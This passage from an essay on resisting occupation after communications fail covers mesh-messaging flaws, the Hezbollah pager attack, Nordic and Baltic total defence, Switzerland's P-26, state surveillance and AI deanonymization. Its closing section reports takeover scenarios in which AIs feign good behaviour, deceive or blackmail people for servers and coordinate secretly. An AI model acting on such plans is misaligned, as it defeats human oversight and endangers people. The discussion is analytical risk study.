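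That October, Bridgefy announced that it was adopting the Signal protocol, the well-tested encryption that WhatsApp also uses. Albrecht, Eikenberg and Paterson, in *Breaking Bridgefy, again*, found that this left most of the earlier problems wholly or partly unsolved. An attacker could still track people and impersonate them in public messages, and could now read private messages in a new way. The app checked who a message was for just before it fetched the encryption key, and an attacker could substitute a different key between the two steps. An update in August 2021 stopped this attack, but the software kit that Bridgefy offered to other developers remained vulnerable.

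Bridgefy later asked for an outside audit, which took 56 working days (7ASecurity, *Pentest Report*, 2023). Its summary reports no problems with the phone-to-phone messaging or the use of the Signal protocol, but several significant weaknesses elsewhere. Encryption doesn't necessarily hide who is communicating with whom, and *Strong Anonymity for Mesh Messaging* (2022) argues that adopting Signal's protocol left many of these problems unsolved.

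Researchers have since designed systems specifically for protests. *FoSAM* (Schadt, Coijanovic and Strufe, 2026) describes a system that changes its encryption keys every minute, so that police who seize a phone can't use its current key to decrypt messages they intercepted earlier. This doesn't protect old messages still stored on the phone. In simulations, 92 to 99 percent of messages arrived in time under most conditions. In a crowded cafeteria, four real phones received 31 of 48 messages, or 65 percent. One phone was too far from the others and got fewer than half of its messages. The test was tiny, but it shows that the system can perform much worse in a crowded room than in simulation.

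In *Amigo*, Inyangson, Radway and colleagues (2025) simulated protests in more detail, including phones that interfere with each other and crowds that scatter when police appear. Earlier designs often did badly under these conditions, because congestion caused more congestion until few messages arrived. Too many phones can clog a mesh, though it needs enough of them to avoid gaps. Their own system, also called Amigo, did better, but they conclude that nobody has yet made secure mesh networks reliable for protests of thousands of people.

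### Hezbollah's pagers

People who distrust smartphones may switch to simpler devices. By early 2024, the leader of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, was telling members to give up their phones because Israel could use them to track people. Many carried pagers instead. An ordinary pager only receives signals, so it doesn't reveal its owner's location.

Israeli intelligence had supplied the pagers through front companies, with explosives hidden in the batteries. On September 17, 2024, thousands of them exploded across Lebanon and in Syria. Handheld radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Reuters later reported that Hezbollah had put some of the pagers through airport-style scanners and found nothing. According to the *Washington Post*, Israel had also used the radios to listen to Hezbollah for years before detonating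 them.

Israel could do this because Hezbollah bought thousands of identical devices from a seller it had not checked well enough. People who suddenly lost their phone network would also need a lot of new equipment quickly and would have even less time to find out who made it.

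## National plans for resisting after the networks fail

A government that expects to lose its networks can buy and check radios in peacetime. It can also decide in advance who will do what, what signal will start the plan, and who may give orders if the capital falls, so that nobody has to send those messages during the war. The French saboteurs who knew their targets before June 1944 needed only a short phrase from the BBC to begin. Sweden, Finland and the Baltic states now prepare whole populations in a similar way under a doctrine they call total defence, which gives civilians, firms and agencies set roles in war alongside the armed forces.

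### Sweden's brochure

In November 2024, Sweden's civil defence agency mailed a brochure to 5.2 million households, according to the Swedish Chamber of Commerce's *The brochure “In case of crisis or war” delivered* (2024). The brochure, the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency's *In case of crisis or war* (2024), describes a duty to serve that lasts from the year residents turn 16 to the end of the year they turn 70. When the government declares the highest state of alert, people with a wartime posting must report to it at once, and everyone else goes to work as usual.

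Sweden's signal for the highest alert is a siren that sounds for 30 seconds, stops for 15, and repeats this pattern for five minutes. Millions of people should already know to respond by turning on a radio that works without mains power and listening to the public station P4. The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency also asks people to store enough food, water and cash for a week, write important phone numbers on paper, and talk to their neighbors about preparing together. In January 2026, it began sending a separate brochure to 130,000 workplaces, according to its *New brochure to strengthen the role of businesses in total defence* (2026).

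The best-known line in the household brochure is "If Sweden is attacked, we will never surrender." The next sentence adds that any suggestion to the contrary is false. The Local's *Sweden releases updated booklet of war precautions in English* (2018) quotes the 2018 edition's fuller wording: "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false."

This rule guards against false orders to surrender. On the day Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, the Norwegian fascist Vidkun Quisling announced on national radio that he had formed a government and told Norwegians to stop resisting. Nine days later, the Swiss authorities told their people to treat any report that doubted the government's will to fight as enemy propaganda. Norway gave its officers similar standing orders in 1949. Under such a rule, people keep resisting whether they hear nothing or hear an order to surrender, so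 an enemy gains little by faking the order.

The drawback is that a government can't easily call off the fighting either. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer in the Philippines, thought leaflets announcing Japan's surrender were forged and stayed in the jungle until 1974, when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. He and his companions killed villagers in the meantime.

The rule also covers only one false claim. Swedes have learned to trust P4, so an occupier that captured its transmitters could send people down the wrong road or tell them to register at a police station. Official channels can also fail without an enemy. In July 2017, the sirens in Stockholm went off by mistake on a Sunday evening, and people who tried the official crisis website found it overloaded.

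### Finland and the Baltic states

Finland relies heavily on preparations that don't depend on communications. Its law requires owners of large new buildings to include a shelter. In 2023, the Interior Ministry counted about 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million of the country's 5.6 million people. It judged that 91 percent could withstand conventional weapons and 83 percent could keep out gas and radiation. But owners have up to 72 hours to get a shelter ready, which would be too long in a surprise attack. The state also stores several months' supply of grain and fuel.

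Finnish men have to do military or civilian service, and most then spend decades in the reserve. In 2015, the Defence Forces wrote to about 900,000 reservists, partly to tell them their role in a crisis. Since 1961, politicians, company directors, editors and officials have attended national defence courses together, so many of the people who would run the country in a war already know one another.

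The Baltic states plan more explicitly for occupation because they have been occupied before. In May 1940, Latvia's cabinet gave its envoy in London, Kārlis Zariņš, emergency powers in case it lost contact with its embassies. Soviet troops occupied Latvia a month later. Latvian diplomats kept several embassies open for the next half century, and many Western governments never accepted the annexation as lawful. The embassies and the refusal to recognize the annexation helped when Latvia regained independence in 1991, but did little for people resisting inside the country.

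Lithuania took a similar step in January 1991, when Soviet troops stormed the television tower in Vilnius. Its parliament authorized the foreign minister to form a government in exile if parliament could no longer act. Estonia now keeps copies of its most important state databases at a data center in Luxembourg, so a government in exile could still check who is a citizen and who owns which land.

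Some constitutions also authorize individuals to resist. Estonia's allows citizens to act on their own initiative against a forcible change of the constitutional order if no other means remain. Lithuania's gives every citizen the right to resist anyone who attacks the country's independence by force. Citizens who lose all contact with the state therefore don't need its permission to act, but they still have no way of knowing when others will act.

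Some of the guidance suits people who cannot contact one another. The manuals that Lithuania's defence ministry has published since 2015 suggest strikes and demonstrations, but also doing one's job worse than usual under an occupier. A clerk who loses files hinders the occupier even if nobody else joins in. Demonstrations and ambushes require people to agree on a time and place.

The Baltic states have local volunteer forces for armed resistance: the Estonian Defence League, the Latvian National Guard and the Lithuanian Riflemen's Union. The Defence League has close to 30,000 members, including its women's and youth organizations. Members train with people from their own area, and some keep their service weapons at home, whereas Home Army fighters in Warsaw first had to move theirs across the city.

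### A manual for everyone and an army for a few

During the Cold War, Switzerland prepared to resist occupation both publicly and secretly. In 1957, the Swiss Non-Commissioned Officers' Association, not the army, published Major Hans von Dach's *Total Resistance*, a guerrilla manual for soldiers cut off from their units and for civilians under occupation. A published manual lets strangers prepare in the same way without meeting, but anyone can read it, including an occupier. Copies of *Total Resistance* later turned up among extremists in West Germany.

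The state's own organization, known as P-26, was secret. According to Moritzi's *Project 26* (2020), it had 40 regions, each with a sleeper region that could take over if the active one failed. Members knew only the others in their own small group. They learned to shoot pistols, shake off pursuers and leave messages in hiding places, and some later trained with radios or explosives. Efrem Cattelan, who ran P-26, wanted more women, but found that they had trouble explaining to their families why they were away for several days.

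Estimates of P-26's membership range from 300 to 400. Even 400 would have meant only about five members for each of the 80 active and sleeper regions. The defence ministry told a parliamentary inquiry that P-26 was only a cadre, which would recruit and train further small groups once war came (PUK EMD, *Vorkommnisse im EMD*, 1990). The ministry expected this to take a long time. New recruits would then have joined when the enemy was looking hardest for them.

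A magazine exposed P-26 in February 1990, soon after the Swiss learned that the federal police kept secret files on many of them. The government dissolved the organization that November.

The inquiry's most serious finding was that it couldn't establish who had the authority to give P-26 orders, although P-26 was supposed to act only on orders. Cattelan admitted that the government had no way to activate P-26 or shut it down, and that the safeguard was the character of the people in charge. One former defence minister said he had accepted advice that it was politically better for him not to know the details. One of the scenarios for using P-26 was a takeover of Switzerland from within by "infiltration," and the inquiry objected that P-26's leaders could have applied this to a lawful change of government.

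Compartmentation made the problem worse. A member who knew only her own group and one superior could hardly judge whether an order was lawful, or whether it came from the enemy.

Swiss Parliament's *Vorkommnisse im EMD* (1990) records the debate on P-26. Carlo Schmid, who chaired the inquiry, objected that P-26 lacked a legal basis, political control and parliamentary oversight. He accused nobody in P-26 of planning a coup and thought some readings of the infiltration scenario were exaggerated. A speaker replied the next day that the constitution itself justified preparing to resist an occupier, and that this outweighed the lack of a statute (Swiss Parliament, 1990).

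P-26's defenders also argued that private groups would form under occupation anyway and become rivals, so an official group should be ready to lead them. The PUK EMD doubted that people would follow the official group if the occupier had silenced the government or forced it to condemn the resistance.

If a resistance organization needs the government's permission to start, an enemy can block it by capturing the government, but an organization that can start without permission could also do so in peacetime. Latvia's instructions of 1940 suggest a partial solution, since they named in advance who would take over and under what circumstances. Somebody would still have to decide whether those circumstances had arisen, perhaps without working communications.

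### Public laws and secret names

Planners have since tried to keep the preparation and drop some of the secrecy. *Resistance Operating Concept (ROC)* (Fiala, Smith and Löfberg, 2020) proposes that a country organize its resistance before an invasion and authorize it by law. It came out of work by US special forces in Europe and the Swedish National Defence University. It gives countries common terms so that they can understand each other and plan together, as Fiala explains in Military Times' *Less door kicking, more resistance* (2021). Special Operations Command Europe adds that the underground and the people who supply and hide it may matter more than guerrillas.

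Publishing the law can also help deter an invasion. The Swiss inquiry pointed out that a resistance nobody has heard of can't deter an invader. It thought parliament could have passed a public law on P-26 without endangering anyone, as long as the names stayed secret.

Keeping members' names secret is hard, and an occupier could use a stolen membership list to decide whom to arrest. After the Soviet Union occupied Estonia in 1940, it disbanded the original Defence League and arrested or deported many of the league's leaders. Today's volunteers wear uniforms and parade in their home towns, so their neighbors know who they are.

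P-26 took more care, but outsiders still knew a good deal about it. *Beziehungen zwischen der Organisation P-26 und analogen Organisationen im Ausland* (Cornu, 1991), an investigating magistrate's report, criticizes P-26's leaders for letting British officials learn some of its planned sites for supply airdrops. P-26 destroyed its receipts every three months, and it also destroyed most papers about its foreign contacts. This protected members but made it hard for Cornu to check what they had done. The defence ministry later lost other documents about P-26, and Swissinfo's *Documents on secret Cold War army unit confirmed missing* reports that a parliamentary committee gave up looking for them.

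More broadly, the PUK EMD argued that the more a country organizes its resistance in peacetime, the easier it is for an enemy to get hold of, and the more it depends on a few people who may fail. P-26 tried to address this with its sleeper regions, which would have helped against arrests in one region but not against the theft of a list covering every region.

Plans that involve everyone can also put civilians in danger. Under the laws of war, soldiers may not attack civilians, but a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses this protection while doing so. Captured resistance fighters can count as prisoners of war if they have a responsible commander, wear a recognizable sign, carry their arms openly and obey the laws of war. A saboteur in ordinary clothes usually fails the requirements to wear a sign and carry arms openly, and an occupier may put her on trial.

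Planners reply that most roles in total defence do not involve combat. The *Resistance Operating Concept* has separate appendices on the law and on nonviolent resistance. A Swedish nurse who goes to work as usual remains a civilian, while a uniformed Defence League member counts as a soldier. But the distinction between civilians and soldiers protects people only if the occupier respects it. In Kherson, the Russians arrested journalists and local officials as well as armed resisters.

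### Exercises and polls

Large exercises only partly test these plans. Estonia's Hedgehog exercise in May 2025 involved about 16,000 people, and Latvia's Namejs that autumn involved about 12,000. Both concentrated on stopping an invasion with allied troops, not on living under occupation for months. Exercises also tend not to cut off a city's phones and power for weeks, because doing so would kill people.

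Secret organizations have tested narrower skills. Cornu found that Zurich's city police once followed members of P-26's predecessor to see whether they could get away. Members of that organization apparently also drove abroad to test their radios, because Switzerland was too small for the distances they had in mind. P-26 members on exercises could carry a paper with a federal police phone number, which a suspicious officer could call to confirm their story.

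Poll results on willingness to fight depend heavily on the question. A Finnish government advisory board regularly asks whether Finns should take up arms in all situations if someone attacks the country, even if the outcome seems uncertain. From 2022 to 2024, around four in five said yes. In 2014, WIN/Gallup International asked people in 64 countries a more personal question, whether they would be willing to fight for their country. In Finland 74 percent said yes, compared with 55 percent in Sweden and 39 percent in Switzerland.

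In Estonian surveys since 2022, about four in five respondents have thought armed resistance necessary, but only about three in five have said they would help defend the country themselves. Russian speakers, roughly a quarter of the population, are less likely to say yes to either question. None of these surveys covers what people would do if they couldn't find out what their neighbors were doing, which by Granovetter's account would determine how many joined in.

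Nobody has yet tried any of the current Nordic or Baltic plans under occupation. The plans are also designed for an invader with human soldiers and officials, who need clerks to file papers and may tire of a costly war. They rely on help from abroad too. Sweden and Finland have joined NATO. Switzerland's P-26 had a mobile command staff that would have gone into exile if necessary, and it bought radios that could reach them there. If the same opponent had cut communications in every country, the staff would have had no refuge, and the operators in Switzerland could not have contacted anyone abroad.

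## Studies of surveillance, and what AI adds to it

Members of a secret resistance can give up phones and radios, but they still have to meet, carry things and trust other people with what they know. Neighbors notice visitors, cameras record who walks where, and somebody may talk. An occupier might therefore find an entirely offline organization before it acts, as secret police did long before they had computers.

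### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, relied mainly on people. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informers, according to the BStU, the agency that took over its files. In a country of 16 million, that is one employee or informer for every 57 people. The count of informers is still somewhat uncertain, and DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports an earlier estimate of 174,000. Most informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues, the same people from whom a secret organization usually recruits.

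Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, tested whether Stasi surveillance did lasting damage. The Stasi's district offices decided how heavily to spy, while almost all other policy came from Berlin. The study therefore compares counties on either side of district borders, where the number of informers differed partly for reasons unrelated to the people who lived there. In the average county, 0.38 percent of residents were active informers. An increase of 0.14 percentage points in that share lowered people's trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation in surveys from 2003 and 2008. That is a small change, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, but the Stasi had been gone for more than a decade. The same increase also lowered monthly incomes by 84 euros.

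Some district offices may have been harsher in other ways, and the study can't fully separate the effects of that harshness from those of the informers. It also measures trust after the regime had fallen, so it doesn't show how many plots the Stasi found. But people who distrust strangers are hard to recruit, and informers can cause that distrust without reporting anything useful. Lichter and colleagues quote a historian who thinks that merely knowing about the Stasi prevented independent discussion in all but the smallest groups.

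Steinert (2022), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, found that East German counties with more spies per monitored person from 1984 to 1988 had fewer political imprisonments and more covert harassment, in which Stasi agents secretly worked to wreck a person's life and relationships. Steinert argues that a regime determined not to miss any opponent will lock up people it is unsure about, so better information reduces the number of arrests. However, the study uses the Stasi's own files to identify opponents, and some of those people may never have organized anything.

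The Stasi could not save East Germany. It knew when and where the Leipzig marchers met, but by October 1989 the government was no longer willing to shoot them. On December 4, citizens occupied the Stasi's office in Erfurt, and on January 15, 1990, protesters stormed its headquarters in Berlin.

### Cameras and arrests in China

China has replaced some of this human work with databases and cameras. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) studied the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. If someone on a police blacklist books a train or plane ticket to Beijing, for example, the system notifies the local police, who can stop the trip.

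The project's second phase brought street cameras to about 660 pilot counties in three waves, completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu compared changes in arrests in these counties with those in the rest of the country. The cameras added about 0.1 political prisoners per county per year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. The first phase, which built population databases and internet monitoring tools, raised local spending on police and courts by 4 to 12 percent.

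The prisoner data come from human rights groups' lists, which miss many cases. The difference between the two groups of counties had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to avoid surveillance, but could not test either explanation. About 82 percent of the recorded detentions were for offenses such as speech, association or spreading information. Many of these people had probably acted fairly openly, so the study provides little evidence of how well cameras find those who hide.

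*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) measures unrest instead of arrests. Chinese police buy more facial-recognition software after protests, so a simple comparison might make the software appear to cause unrest. To avoid this problem, the study uses weather, which nobody controls. Some weather conditions make protest more likely on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. Where police had previously bought one standard deviation more facial-recognition software, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had bought more of both software and high-resolution cameras, it was about half as large. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, presumably because someone still had to watch the video.

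Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so places that bought more software may have controlled protest better for other reasons. Beraja and colleagues checked one of these, a generally more modern local government, and found that software bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. The estimate of a quarter is only borderline statistically significant. The counts of unrest come from media reports, so they would miss conspiracies that the police broke up before they became public or never noticed.

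Fear probably accounts for part of the effect, as it did in East Germany. But *State surveillance and collective dissent*, by Nandong, presents a theoretical model in which surveillance can also increase dissent by helping citizens coordinate when they have access to public information. People who had lost their communications would have much less of that information, so surveillance would affect them mostly through fear.

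### Xinjiang's police platform

The most intrusive system that outsiders have examined in detail is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, in western China. The government there has subjected 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to what it calls a campaign against terrorism. Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained the mobile app officials use to connect to the platform and reverse-engineered it. Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App to Spy* reports that this took 14 months, with help from the German security firm Cure53.

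The platform combined data from several sources. Cameras, some with facial recognition, recorded faces and license plates. Other devices collected the identifying numbers of nearby phones and computers. Police scanned identity cards at checkpoints. Officials visited homes and entered what they learned about a family's religious habits, travel and relatives abroad.

Much of what the system flagged was legal and ordinary. It could prompt an investigation of someone who used an unusual amount of electricity, had a phone registered to another person, installed WhatsApp or a VPN, rarely spoke to the neighbors or seldom used the front door. An officer then had to find and question the person, and often searched their phone. The authorities detained some of the people it flagged and sent them to political education camps. The system also restricted people outside the camps, whose movements could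 set off an alert at a checkpoint. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, quoted in the Taipei Times (2019), compares these restrictions to a series of bigger pens with "virtual fences."

The *China Cables*, leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. Outsiders do not know how many had planned violence, but a 2023 Human Rights Watch investigation suggests that very few had. Over nine months, police in the regional capital, Ürümqi, checked 1.2 million phones against a list of forbidden files and found matches on about 1,400. More than half of the matching files were ordinary religious material, and about 13 percent showed violence or called for it.

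All this took a great deal of labor. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 security jobs that Xinjiang advertised in the year from August 2016. The platform also depended on nearly everyone carrying a phone, which made the few people who left theirs at home stand out. After a general blackout nobody is using a phone, so being without one no longer singles anyone out.

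### Finding a thousand people among ten million

Even an excellent detection system has trouble finding something rare. Suppose 1,000 people in an occupied country of 10 million are organizing in secret, and the occupier has a test that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. No known test for secret organizing is this good.

The test flags 990 of the 1,000 organizers. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,999,000 people, which is about 100,000 false positives. Only about one flagged person in a hundred is an organizer.

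If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would keep 99 percent of the 990 organizers, or about 980, and 1 percent of the 100,000 innocent people, or about 1,000. About half of the people still on the list would then be organizers. A third such test would leave about 970 organizers and 10 innocent people.

| Tests | Organizers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Organizers as a share of those flagged |
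|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 990 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| Two independent tests | about 980 | about 1,000 | 49% |
| Two tests, with the second repeating half of the first one's false positives | about 980 | about 50,000 | 2% |

In the past, the second test was usually a follow-up investigation, which required people. If an investigator needs one working day per case, checking 101,000 people takes about 460 years of work. A team of 100 would need more than four years, and by then the organizers would probably have acted. The Stasi had the same problem with its wiretaps. Lichter and colleagues mention two million bugged telephone conversations. If each lasted five minutes, listening to them all once would take one person more than 90 years of full-time work.

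AI removes much of this limit. Software can transcribe speech for less than a cent a minute, so those two million conversations would cost under $100,000. If a language model could review a person's file for five dollars, it could review all 101,000 for about half a million dollars, and many copies could work at the same time. The occupier could skip the first test and open a file on every person in the country for $50 million.

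But cheap reviews only help if they add new information. The first test might flag a plumber who visits many homes at odd hours and often pays in cash, because his movements look like a courier's. A language model that reads the same record of his movements may well make the same mistake. Running ten copies of the model would hardly help, since they tend to give the same answer. If the second test repeats even half of the first one's false positives, about 50,000 innocent people remain flagged, and only one flagged person in fifty is an organizer.

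The same applies to the organizers the tests miss. If 300 of the 1,000 have left no trace in any database, running more models on those databases won't find them. The occupier would need a new source, such as an informer or a search of somebody's home, and these are harder to multiply than software.

False positives protect a resistance less than this arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. The occupier doesn't have to find everyone, because one arrested organizer may expose the rest of a cell. It may also not care about innocent people. A government that needs taxpayers and workers will hesitate to imprison 100,000 of them to catch 990 organizers, but Xinjiang's authorities sent almost two-thirds of the people flagged in that one week to camps. Steinert's argument about East Germany also applies, since a regime that mainly fears missing someone will accept many false positives. Imprisoning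 100,000 people would still require guards and cells, and it might turn their families against the occupier.

### Sensors that don't need a phone

Cameras on aircraft can track people who carry no electronics. In 2020, a private company flew planes over Baltimore for the city's police for six months and photographed about 32 square miles every second. Each person appeared as a dot too blurred to recognize. Analysts traced the dots backward and forward from a crime scene and used cameras on the ground to identify the people. The planes flew in daylight and good weather. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the program probably violated the US Constitution, but no such court would restrain an occupier. Tracing the dots by hand was slow, but software can increasingly do it.

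Software can also recognize people by how they walk, even when it can't see their faces. Chao Fan and colleagues (2023), in *OpenGait*, tested one method on several collections of video. In a laboratory collection, it picked the right person 97.6 percent of the time when people walked normally. Accuracy fell to 77.4 percent after people put on a coat, and was 64.6 percent on video from supermarket cameras, where people turned, stopped and walked behind shelves. Newer methods do better on the supermarket video, but still make many more mistakes there than in the laboratory.

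Wi-Fi signals change slightly when a person walks through them. In *BFId* (2025), Julian Todt, Felix Morsbach and Thorsten Strufe used these changes to identify 197 volunteers with 99.5 percent accuracy. The volunteers didn't need to carry a device, because the method uses signals that other people's devices send to an ordinary router. Danilo Avola and colleagues (2025) reported 95.5 percent accuracy for a similar system, *WhoFi*, but tested it on only 14 people.

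In these Wi-Fi tests and in most gait tests, the system had earlier recordings of everyone involved and only had to choose among them. A city is much harder, because the occupier would first need a recording of each resident, and the system would have to recognize when a passer-by matched none of them. Rooms also change as people move the furniture. Even if the 99.5 percent accuracy held up among 10 million people, checking each of them once would produce 50,000 wrong identifications. The sensors are more useful once the police have a suspect, because the police can then follow one known person instead of searching for an unknown one, although knowing that two people met doesn't reveal what they said.

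### Naming anonymous writers

Underground writers have long hidden behind false names, and language models are making it harder for them to stay anonymous. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal details such as location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. It used hints in the comments, such as a mention of a "hook turn," a traffic maneuver associated with Melbourne.

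Simon Lermen and colleagues went further in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) by trying to identify the writers. In their best result, the models correctly identified 68 percent of people, and 90 percent of the names they gave were right. The best older method identified almost nobody at that precision. A search by an AI agent with internet access cost a few dollars per person.

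The test conditions favored the models. The researchers needed people whose real identity they could establish in order to check the answers, and one group consisted of users who had linked their anonymous account to a professional profile themselves. The researchers removed the link before the test, but these people had never tried very hard to hide. They had also written a lot online. A resister who writes one leaflet a month gives a model much less text to work with, though an occupier with copies of her emails and posts from before the invasion could compare the leaflets with those, even after the network is lost.

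Identifying a writer is still not enough to find a plot. Someone who complains online is easy to identify, but the person storing explosives may never have written about politics.

### Warnings before October 7, 2023

On October 7, 2023, the Palestinian group Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The attackers took 251 hostages. Israel had one of the world's best-equipped intelligence services and had watched Gaza for years with cameras, drones, balloons and wiretaps. It also controlled much of the infrastructure that Gaza's phone network depended on.

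Hamas prepared largely offline. CNN reported that a small group of planners had used wired telephones in the tunnels under Gaza for two years. According to the *Guardian*, most of the fighters learned of the attack only that morning. Before dawn, commanders passed word to men who had been training regularly to attend prayers at their usual mosques, where they received orders and weapons. As in the Sobibor revolt, people who had learned their part in advance needed little notice. Thousands crossed into Israel that day.

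Israel nevertheless had several warnings. The *New York Times* reported that more than a year earlier, Israeli officials had obtained a plan of about 40 pages for an attack much like the real one. They called it "Jericho Wall." In July 2023, an analyst warned that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Young soldiers who watched the border through cameras had also reported unusual training. On the night before the attack, dozens of Israeli SIM cards became active in Gaza. The security services noticed, but the same thing had happened before without an attack.

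Senior officers believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a war, so they interpreted each sign as an exercise or a boast. More sensors would not have corrected that belief. An AI might have, because it could have compared the July exercise with the plan page by page, and career concerns would not have affected its assessment. But it might also have learned from years of false alarms that such signs usually meant nothing. The officers in 2023 had to pick out the warnings that mattered from a great many that did not, without the hindsight readers have today.

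The case is also a limited guide to resistance under occupation. Hamas governed Gaza, so it could train fighters in the open and had no Israeli police in its streets, advantages that a resistance in an occupied city would lack.

### Fast targeting in Iran

In the 2026 war on Iran, the American military used Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to help choose and strike targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Planners had presumably chosen many of them beforehand.

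One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it is unclear how much the software contributed. But a faster system doesn't update old intelligence, and it leaves people less time to notice that a building's use has changed.

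Outdated information would be an even bigger problem for an occupier hunting organizers, because a person, unlike a building, can move overnight. The occupier would have to update its records constantly, using sensors that still worked.

### What the sensors themselves need

Most sensors need electricity and some way to send their data. A high-definition street camera produces about 4 megabits a second, so 1,000 cameras produce about 43 terabytes a day. If the power fails, ordinary street cameras stop, and so do the routers that Wi-Fi sensing depends on. An occupier that cuts the phone network also loses the calls and messages it could have intercepted.

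It can avoid some of these losses with its own equipment. Batteries or generators can keep selected cameras running, and a camera with its own processor can recognize a face and send only a name and a time. Drones and satellites don't need the local grid, but small drones usually have to land within an hour to recharge, large ones need fuel, runways and crews, and most imaging satellites pass over a city only briefly.

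These separate systems can fail too. On October 7, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the towers that carried signals from Israel's border cameras and remote-controlled guns. Soldiers in the control rooms could no longer see parts of the fence while the attackers were crossing it.

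## Arguments about an AI that cuts human communications

An AI that watched people through cameras and drones would have to keep those devices and its own computers powered. No AI has ever tried to rule people who were resisting it, so researchers and essayists write scenarios or run wargames in which people act out a crisis. These exercises can expose gaps in reasoning but cannot show what would happen.

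### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, considers whether AIs would win if they turned on people, leaving aside why they might. He assumes they would work together, and argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could win through numbers. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a machine far cleverer than any person.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.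 The inputs are rough. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, though he notes that using all her central figures would give even more copies.

People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would behave well until they had buildings and servers of their own, which they might get by paying, deceiving or blackmailing people into renting them. In this story, the AIs start out as the secret resistance. They have to recruit helpers, hide their plans and agree on when to act while people control the electricity and the network. Karnofsky suggests in a footnote that the AIs could coordinate by emailing each other.

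Skeptics on AI forums reply that people would also have AIs on their side, from several companies, and that these might have far more computing power than the hostile ones. Others answer that the most capable AIs will probably be copies or variants of a single model, so if one is hostile, most will be. Karnofsky's argument is much weaker if the skeptics are right.

### An enemy people may not recognize

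Forum users also argue that people would never see the conflict as humanity against a machine. An AI gaining power would always have a respectable reason for what it did and would stay useful to somebody, so anyone who demanded drastic action would risk looking hysterical. The AI could also offer its help to a political party, a company or a dictator, and some would accept. Millions of people might privately suspect the AI without their suspicion ever becoming common knowledge.

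One objection is that a powerful AI would have no reason to spend years hiding its aims, because it might win sooner by poisoning water supplies or building drones.

Some people who outline how an AI could take over suggest that shutting down human communications might be enough. They usually mention it in passing, as one step in a plan that also includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, and don't explain why it would work alone.

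An AI that wants to keep people unsure of its intentions should leave their phones working, because a worldwide blackout would be a public event, like New York's in 1977. People would quickly realize that everyone around them had lost service too, though they still wouldn't know who was responsible.

### How hard people are to kill

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organization RAND, argues the other side in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to wipe out, then tried to disprove it.

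According to Vermeer's Scientific American article, some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But Vermeer's team found that a combination of diseases could probably kill almost everyone it reached, and that a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction.

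This argument is about extinction, but people can lose power without dying out. Spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, 800,000 survivors would have about 170 square kilometers each. Being so far apart would make them hard to kill, but it would also make organizing them difficult.

Critics of Vermeer's approach point out that conquerors rarely need to kill many people to take over a country. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, out of a Dutch population of about nine million, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. The army had already been losing for several days, and a Dutch resistance still formed in the following years. Extinction, loss of power and the end of resistance are therefore different outcomes, and Vermeer's calculations cover only extinction.

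### Four runs of a wargame

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in the spring of 2025. About 50 people took part, 11 to 14 at a time, and 17 of them were current or former US officials. In each two-hour session, they played the president's senior national security advisers.

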